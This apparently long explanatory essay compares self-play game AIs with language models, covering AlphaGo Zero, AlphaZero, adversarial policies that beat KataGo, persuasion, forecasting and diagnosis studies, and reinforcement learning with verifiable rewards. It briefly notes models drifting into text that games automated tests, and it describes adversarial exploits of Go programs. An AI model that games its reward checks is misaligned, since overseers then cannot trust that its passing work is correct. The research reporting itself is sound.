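One result favours learning from people. The reinforcement-trained network played better on its own, but the search worked better when the network trained on human moves suggested the moves. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. But the value network, which estimates who will win, did better when it learned from the reinforcement-trained network's games.

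### One turn of the AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and no human games. Its single network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it improved by repeating a cycle in which the network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network then learns from those moves.

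Each search consists of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. At each step, it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the probability the network gave the move. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves in that position. The second term, weighted by the constant c, is a bonus for moves with a high P(a) and a low N(a), and it shrinks as more simulations try the move.

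Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has run 16 simulations from it, and c is 1. The square root of N is then 4.

| Move | P(a) | N(a) | Q(a) | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.18 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the value there, say 0.45. B's average rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and its total to 0.40, while A's total is still about 0.29, so the search tries B again. If B continues to do well, it might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, while A gets 352 and C gets 48.

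These counts give search probabilities of 75 percent for B, 22 percent for A and 3 percent for C. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program chooses at random according to these probabilities, which gives the games variety. After that, it plays the move with the most simulations. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.

Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets. If the search probabilities are π(a), the network's own probabilities are p(a), its estimate of the result is v, and the actual result z is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, then training lowers

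(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

plus a small penalty for large parameters. The first term improves the estimate of who is winning. The second is the cross-entropy loss that also trains language models, except that the target is a set of probabilities and not a single recorded choice. In the example, this term is 1.08 before training. It would fall to its minimum of 0.65 if the network matched the search exactly and gave B a probability of 75 percent instead of 30 percent.

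AlphaGo Zero's network therefore also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search. Proposition 1 still applies to this part of each round, so a network that perfectly copied the search probabilities would play no better than a player who sampled moves from them. But the improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, so the source improves along with the network, which cannot happen with a fixed collection of human games.

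Search can promote an unpopular move that turns out well, as it did with B, whereas a low temperature suppresses unpopular moves. The program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position so that every move has some chance.

The additional knowledge comes from the rules of Go, which specify what position follows each move and who has won at the end. Every game between two copies of the program has a winner, so even random players produce results to learn from. In the first run, the program played 25,000 games against itself in each round. A new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it.

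### Self-play against human games

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 in a match after training. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues compared it with earlier versions, including AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

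| Program | Training on human games | Search during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | No | 3055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | Yes | Yes | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | At the start | Yes | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5185 |

Search during play raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points. Without search, its network played nearly as well as the full AlphaGo Fan program, but was rated 684 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol. The trained network could therefore play at a professional level by recognising patterns, but the program needed search to be clearly superhuman. Search contributed more than the 2,130 points, because the network had also learned from the searches made during 29 million games of self-play.

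The researchers also directly compared learning from people with learning from self-play. They trained a network of the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero on human games from KGS, and gave it the same kind of search. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Self-taught, 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% |
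| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. A network can therefore predict human moves better yet choose worse ones, because training on human games also rewards it for predicting mistakes.

The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, although its training included no human games. The figures in the paper's table show this, but its text states the opposite. The comparison of winner predictions is not quite fair, because game results were given only a hundredth of their usual weight in the human-trained network's training to stop it memorising them.

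The two kinds of skill still overlapped a great deal. AlphaGo Zero chose the professional's move about half the time, and the larger, stronger version did so slightly more often, at 51.3 percent. During training, it found several corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred new variations on them. After three hours of training, it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. But it learned to read ladders, long chains of forced captures that beginners learn early, only much later in training.

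### AlphaZero

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training separately for each. It received the rules but no human games or evaluation formula. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and Elmo, the leading shogi program, after less than two. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games.

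AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which moves to examine. But its score of 64 points out of 100 corresponds to a rating advantage of only about 100 points. The match may also exaggerate the difference, because Stockfish had just one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which is little for a program that examines so many.

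AlphaZero and Stockfish reached superhuman chess in different ways. In 2017 Stockfish still used an evaluation formula that people had designed and many special rules for deciding which moves to skip. AlphaZero replaced these with a network that learned from its own games. It also independently discovered the 12 most popular human openings and played each of them often at some stage of training.

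Search raised AlphaZero's rating in chess less than it raised AlphaGo Zero's in Go. In the tournament of chess programs that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero was rated 478 points higher with search than without it. Part of this difference between the games comes from the rating scale, because strong chess players often draw, which keeps their ratings closer together.

### What Sutton, Silver and Patel conclude

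Silver and colleagues write in the AlphaGo Zero paper that human data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems that learn from it, while systems that learn from their own experience can in principle exceed human abilities. In DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) add that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote in a commentary, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning can far outperform systems that depend on what human experts know.

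David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and later founded Ineffable Intelligence, continued to argue in 2025 and 2026 that superhuman ability has to come from experience. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the case against language models in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so a system can check whether what it knows is correct. A language model learns what a person said in some situation. Sutton argues that it therefore has no goal and no standard for a right answer, so what it learns cannot count even as a first guess at the truth.

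Patel asked Sutton why a system should not start with human knowledge and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this need not be bad in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become attached to the human knowledge, and that more scalable methods then overtake them. His example was AlphaZero, which he said improved on AlphaGo by not using human knowledge.

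In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replies that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it started from human games. AlphaZero was better, but Patel takes this to mean that human data does no harm and just stops helping much at a large enough scale. He compares human data to fossil fuels, which people needed before they could build solar panels. He adds that reinforcement learning alone could not have produced a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because the model first needed a reasonable idea of how people approach such problems.

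The programs support Patel on the narrow point that starting with human games does not prevent superhuman play. AlphaGo Master is the best test because it used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began with human games. It played far better than the top professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11, which is consistent with their 327-point rating difference. But Master also used human-designed features and rollouts, so we cannot tell how much of the difference was due to the human games.

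The much larger difference between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero is even weaker evidence that human games did harm. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same self-play games. Changing the type of network raised the rating by more than 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. AlphaGo Zero had both of these improvements over AlphaGo Lee, so Sutton's explanation leaves out much of why the later programs were better.

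Sutton and Silver have better support for their claim that imitation alone did not produce superhuman play. All the superhuman Go programs learned from self-play and used search. With the same network design, self-play with search led to much better play than training on the available human games. However, the human-move networks do not show that imitation cannot exceed the human level, because they never reached that level. AlphaGo's first network was weaker than the amateurs it learned from, which suggests that it was limited by how well it imitated them.

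Self-play was also easier to start in Go than it would be in most other subjects. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because one of the two players always won. A language model that began with random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. This problem, which Go did not have, gives Patel a reason to start with human text. Sutton accepts that mathematics at least provides the goal of finding a proof.

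### Strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

Superhuman Go programs can lose to opponents that play badly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. These adversaries could run copies of KataGo's network to predict its moves. Training the more successful adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

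The first adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without search by getting it to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

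This adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results, because the adversary would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the adversary.

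People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS, without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a human professional practically certain to win. Others have since beaten several more top programs this way.

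KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary then almost never won, but it began to win again after the researchers trained it further. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) repeated the attack on later versions.

| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Games won by the newest adversary |
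|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows show that each round of extra training fixed the known version of the trick without teaching KataGo to judge all such positions. They don't form a steady trend, because the adversaries also differed. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind might eventually make the attack take too much computation to find.

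The weakness probably comes from self-play. In theory, ideal self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But a real program learns mostly from the positions its own games reach, and two strong copies of KataGo are unlikely to build and attack large rings. Training on human text also leaves some situations out, and self-play reduces this problem without removing it.

Sceptics can fairly take this as evidence that superhuman results do not require a sound general grasp of the game. A person who understood why groups of stones live or die would be unlikely to lose a ring like this so often, and even a huge amount of search did not make up for what the network had failed to learn. "Superhuman" in Go therefore describes results against opponents who are trying to play well, and a superhuman program can still lose to a weak player who knows its blind spot.

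The exploits are not evidence that learning programs are limited to human performance, though. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had studied with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the exploits before. Another learning program found the winning strategy, and people then copied it.

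## What chess has that many language tasks lack

Self-play and search made chess and Go programs superhuman partly because these games have exact rules, full information, a single goal and a result that nobody disputes, and because a computer can simulate them perfectly with very little computation. Most things people do with language lack at least one of these features, so sceptics can reasonably ask whether we can learn anything about language from these games.

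### Five features of chess

Exact rules let a chess program list every legal move and compute the position that follows. Search programs such as Deep Blue depend on this. In a conversation, a speaker can say anything, and no rule determines the reply. Some language tasks do have exact rules, such as writing formal proofs and computer programs, where a proof checker or compiler applies them to every line.

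AlphaGo Zero could learn from every game it played because each game had an undisputed result. Some language tasks have a similarly clear result. A forecast event either happens or doesn't, and a fundraiser can count the money an appeal raises. But two good editors can disagree about which of two essays is better, and when they do, a program has no clear result to learn from.

A Go program can learn from games it plays against itself because those are real games of Go. A program can't produce real examples of a patient's illness or a voter's reaction this way. Another language model can play the voter, but then the program learns what persuades that model, which may not persuade a real voter.

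Chess is a game of full information, so nearly everything relevant to the best move is on the board. A doctor, by contrast, has to decide which tests to order, and a forecaster can't observe the future. But hidden information handicaps people as well as machines. Cunningham's list of games in which computers have caught up with people includes backgammon, which uses dice, and StarCraft, which hides much of the map from the players.

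Chess has a single goal, so one number, such as an Elo rating, can measure a player's strength. A doctor, by contrast, has to find the right diagnosis, avoid missing a dangerous one and not order needless tests. If a program does better than a doctor on one of these and worse on another, whether it is better overall depends on how much weight each gets.

| Feature | Chess | Formal proof | Forecasting | Diagnosis | Persuasion |
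|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Undisputed result | Yes | Yes | Usually, after the event | Sometimes | Yes, for donations |
| Free, perfect simulation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Full information | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single goal | Yes | Yes | Yes, accuracy | No | Yes, if only persuading counts |

Without exact rules and unlimited simulation, a program cannot improve the way AlphaGo Zero did, but it can still cancel out errors, combine what different people know, or learn from better data. The lack of an undisputed result creates a different problem, because it is unclear what "better than the best human" would mean.

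### When human usage is the standard

Cunningham thinks imitators can outperform people at many things, but not at understanding language. A sentence means what people take it to mean, so by definition no program can outperform people on questions of meaning. If a program interpreted a word differently from every English speaker, the program would be wrong. In chess, by contrast, a move can lose even if every player in the world thinks it is good.

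Even when human judgments define the correct answer, a program can beat individuals. Suppose 100 people read a set of ambiguous sentences, the majority reading counts as correct, and each person agrees with it 90 percent of the time. A model that always gave the majority reading would score 100 percent and beat all of them. That is superhuman in the strong sense, but the model could only equal the majority, and many people would have given the same answer on every sentence. Cunningham explains some of the high scores on language tests this way. In other cases, experts set the answers and the test compares the model with amateurs. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), which Cunningham also cites, argues that claims of superhuman language understanding are considerably exaggerated.

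Cunningham allows one small exception. A long string of repetitions of "buffalo" can be a grammatical English sentence, since the word can name an animal or a city, or be a verb meaning "to bully". Almost nobody can work out the sentence's meaning without help, but a program might.

The argument is sound for grammar, meaning and idiom, but it doesn't limit how many languages or styles one system can handle. Catalan made up 0.02 percent of GPT-3's training text, yet the model answered questions in Catalan fairly well. Cunningham infers that the model could give answers that no Catalan speaker knew.

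The argument also does not cover tasks that people carry out in language but whose success depends on something outside language. For example, whether "The patient has pneumonia" is true depends on the patient's lungs, even though the sentence means whatever English speakers take it to mean.

The two cases are easy to confuse because researchers often use human answers to score both. Most image recognition tests treat human labels as the truth, so a program loses a point if it spots a dog the labellers missed. Cunningham suggests avoiding this by taking new photographs of dogs, or by blurring photographs whose contents are known. That would work because the label only stood in for a fact about the dog. No similar fact could show that all speakers are wrong about what a word means.

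### Guessing the next token

Next-token prediction has an outside measure, the token that the writer actually used. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read random passages from the web and guess one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26 and 32 percent.

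People aren't used to thinking in tokens, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people judged which of two tokens was the real one and how confident they were. They scored worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, though some found the scoring confusing and people are generally bad at giving precise probabilities.

A model trained on human text can therefore beat people at predicting human text. This refutes the broadest version of the ceiling argument but reveals little about thinking, since GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than the people it beat. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge, and could still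 be poor at planning. The people's 29 percent accuracy happens to match that of the 5-gram model in the Infini-gram study, although that model was tested on different text. If people who understand a passage guess about as well as a table of counts, guessing accuracy is a poor measure of understanding.

### Persuasion

In 2023, Cunningham found no study in which language models were clearly more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, have since run a much tougher comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and then rated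 it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

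The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but did not improve significantly. In the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence a person, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

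The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the systems to human message length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI's nor the humans' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

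A win through speed still counts, since Deep Blue also beat Kasparov by doing familiar things much faster. At persuading strangers by text message, these systems are superhuman in the strong sense, at least compared with the experts tested. But the experiments don't show that they argue better than a debater, or that their advantage would extend to speech or to people who know each other. The interface may also have slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

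The experiments also don't test pure imitation, because the models had training beyond next-token prediction, and the researchers told them to use a strategy that had worked in earlier experiments. They do show how slow it is to learn from real listeners. The 18,978 conversations took place over seven months, while AlphaGo Zero played that many games in about 17 minutes.

### Forecasting

Forecasting has a single goal and usually a clear result once the event is over, but no simulation can reveal the answer beforehand. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares AI programs with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In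 the summer 2026 round, they still took the top four places in the individual ranking and beat a team of all 274 bots by 12 points, so adding more bots did not cancel enough errors to make up for the weaker ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them in July 2026. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from their earlier scores. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

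Some of the questions came from prediction markets, and the forecasters could see the current market price, which reflects the combined judgment of many people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten that price by August. The 527 included the best AI system and the superforecasters' median forecast. So on these questions, a system could come close to the top by copying the market price, and no one has shown that any forecaster is superhuman in the medium sense of beating people's combined answer.

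In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this carries over to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The tournament results are stronger evidence that AI forecasters equal top humans than that they beat them. Most of the leading systems also look up news or combine several models, so their success can't be credited to next-token prediction alone.

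### Diagnosis

In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave real emergency records to a preview version of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the model was compared with two experienced physicians, and all three had only the information available at the time. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior doctors on 154 emergency patients in China. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 90.0 percent of the time, compared with 77.5 percent for the doctors.

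In these comparisons, models beat a few doctors, some of them inexperienced, which is far from beating the best. The models also worked from records compiled by someone else. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) made models request the evidence on patients with chest pain step by step, as a doctor would. Four emergency physicians did the same task and missed 33.6 percent of the dangerous diagnoses, a lower rate than four of the models. But they also ran up higher costs than any model, and their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6 to 50 percent in a set-up that was unfamiliar to them. Models typically failed because they let a single test result outweigh the patient's history. A program can therefore be better than doctors at interpreting a complete record without being better at deciding what information to gather, a skill that chess doesn't test.

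### Easy questions and consistency

Models that do well on these tasks still fail at things most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

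A model can score that low without making many mistakes. Gemini 4 Neon answered 96.8 percent of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right 59 percent of the time (0.968^16). It actually did so 85.8 percent of the time, because its errors were concentrated on certain questions.

The test also doesn't show that people are more consistent. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. The selection of questions also favoured people. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and they kept an original question only if at least three of four people had got it right.

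The models' mistakes, however, differed from people's. Across the 18 models tested, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading an image. In the larger set of questions the researchers chose from, people did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones, while the models' order was the reverse. Much of the unevenness therefore comes from vision rather than language. But in 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had been changed. A program that relied on which answers usually follow which words would fail in this way, and models that can forecast about as well as professionals still do.

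None of this overturns a superhuman result on a stated task, because the scores for persuasion and forecasting already include the models' bad conversations and bad forecasts. But it does weaken the case for inferring general competence from one such result, as the KataGo exploits did within Go. How much it matters also depends on the task. An occasional absurd answer is tolerable from a forecaster with the best average, but a program that diagnoses better than doctors on average could still do more harm than they do if its rare mistakes are dangerous and nobody catches them.

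## Training language models on answers that can be checked

Formal proofs and computer programs are the language tasks most like chess, because a computer can check whether the result is right. After training language models on next-token prediction, developers now train them on these tasks with a checkable reward, meaning one set by an automatic test of correctness. In 2026, AI systems built on language models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

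### Sampling, testing and reinforcing

The model receives a question and writes several answers, at a temperature high enough for them to differ. A program then tests each answer. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the usual rule, a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches and 0 otherwise. A computer program passes if it produces the right output on examples, and a formal proof passes if a proof checker accepts every step. Training then makes the tokens of successful answers more likely and those of failed answers less likely.

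A popular method called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the calculation:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model begins 25 percent of its answers with a diagram, and these are always correct. It begins the rest with a guess, and these are always wrong. In a group of eight answers, two begin with a diagram. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

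Inside the network, each way of beginning has a score, which softmax turns into a probability. The update changes the score of an option in proportion to the average, over the eight answers, of

advantage × (1 if the answer took this option, otherwise 0, minus the option's probability)

For the diagram this average is (2 × 1.73 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.58 × 0.25)/8, or 0.43, and for the guess it is −0.43. With a step size of 0.5, far larger than in real training, the chance of a diagram rises from 25 to 34 percent. If all eight answers had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean, so the model would have learned nothing from the question.

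A model that pursues only the reward may drift into odd text that happens to pass the tests. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

expected reward − β × D(π, π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. For a single question, the policy that maximises this gives each answer y a probability proportional to

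π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the answer's reward. With β = 0.25, a correct answer gains a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over a wrong one. If the starting model was right 5 percent of the time, the new policy is right 74 percent of the time. An answer that had a probability of exactly zero would keep it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without the usual step of imitating worked solutions. It started from a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned by predicting text. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had laid out its reasoning and answer in the requested format. Training raised the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, from 15.6 to 71.0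 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7 percent.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly rechecked and corrected its own steps. This self-correction weakens LeCun's argument that a model's errors must accumulate as it writes. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such self-reflection as developing spontaneously. However, Zichen Liu and colleagues found some of it in the starting model's answers too (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025), so the training probably made an existing behavior more common.

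Rewarding the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer changes when its written reasoning is cut short, and whether another model can work out the answer from that reasoning. It concludes that rewarding final answers does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or that a reader can verify it.

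### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes how it was trained. Its network learned first from text and code, then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. Another language model translated about a million mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on those that Lean verified. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still practise on them because each was a precise statement to prove or disprove.

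At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. However, people had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and it took up to three days on a problem. Before solving the hardest problems, it generated many variants of them and trained on those.

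| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A model trained on text | A model trained on text and code, then on human proofs |
| Tasks | Games against itself | Questions with known answers | Translated problems and variants of them |
| Reward | The rules determine the winner | The answer matches or the tests pass | Lean accepts the proof |
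| Search in training | 1,600 simulations a move | None, only repeated sampling | Tree search over proof steps |
| The network learns from | The search's move probabilities and the result | Its own answers, weighted by advantage | Proofs and disproofs that the search found |

R1-Zero has no search to improve on the model's first answers, so it relies on the checker alone. The answers that pass are better than the model's average answer, and learning from them makes the next batch better. Proposition 1 does not limit this process to the human level, because human experts no longer produce the data. But AlphaGo Zero also had an opponent that was always as strong as itself, which kept the games at a useful difficulty. A fixed list of questions doesn't get harder as the model improves, and a model can learn nothing from questions it never gets right. AlphaProof partly makes up for this by training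 on variants of a problem.

### Does the training add ability?

If a model gets a question right with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05 and k = 64, this is about 0.96, so a model that fails on 95% of first attempts may still be very likely to succeed at least once in 64. This raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only reduces the number of attempts it needs on problems it would have solved eventually.

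Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts. On 30 AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model eventually solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

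An invented example shows how the order can reverse. A base model solves each of two questions 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a question in one attempt has risen from 5 to 45 percent, but its average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts has fallen from 96 to 50 percent. This narrowing is a known side effect of training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) calls it entropy collapse, in which the model becomes overconfident early in training and stops trying alternatives.

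Guessing is also more likely to succeed when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so guessing does not explain all of the correct answers. Xumeng Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026), counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k. Their result depends on how reliable the judging model is.

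Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved nearly all of them. When the models were allowed many attempts, training helped least, and sometimes hurt, on the kinds of problems the starting model already handled well, many of them in mathematics. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested problems of that kind, so the two sets of results are compatible.

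The most recent paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), accepts Yue and colleagues' finding for standard training. It attributes the finding to the lack of a training signal on problems where every sampled answer fails, which are the ones that would require new reasoning. If each answer has a 5 percent chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains a correct one 56 percent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 percent, that falls to 1.6 percent. The paper argues that some outside structure, such as the curriculum it uses, has to make these problems learnable, and that the model can then go beyond what its base model could do.

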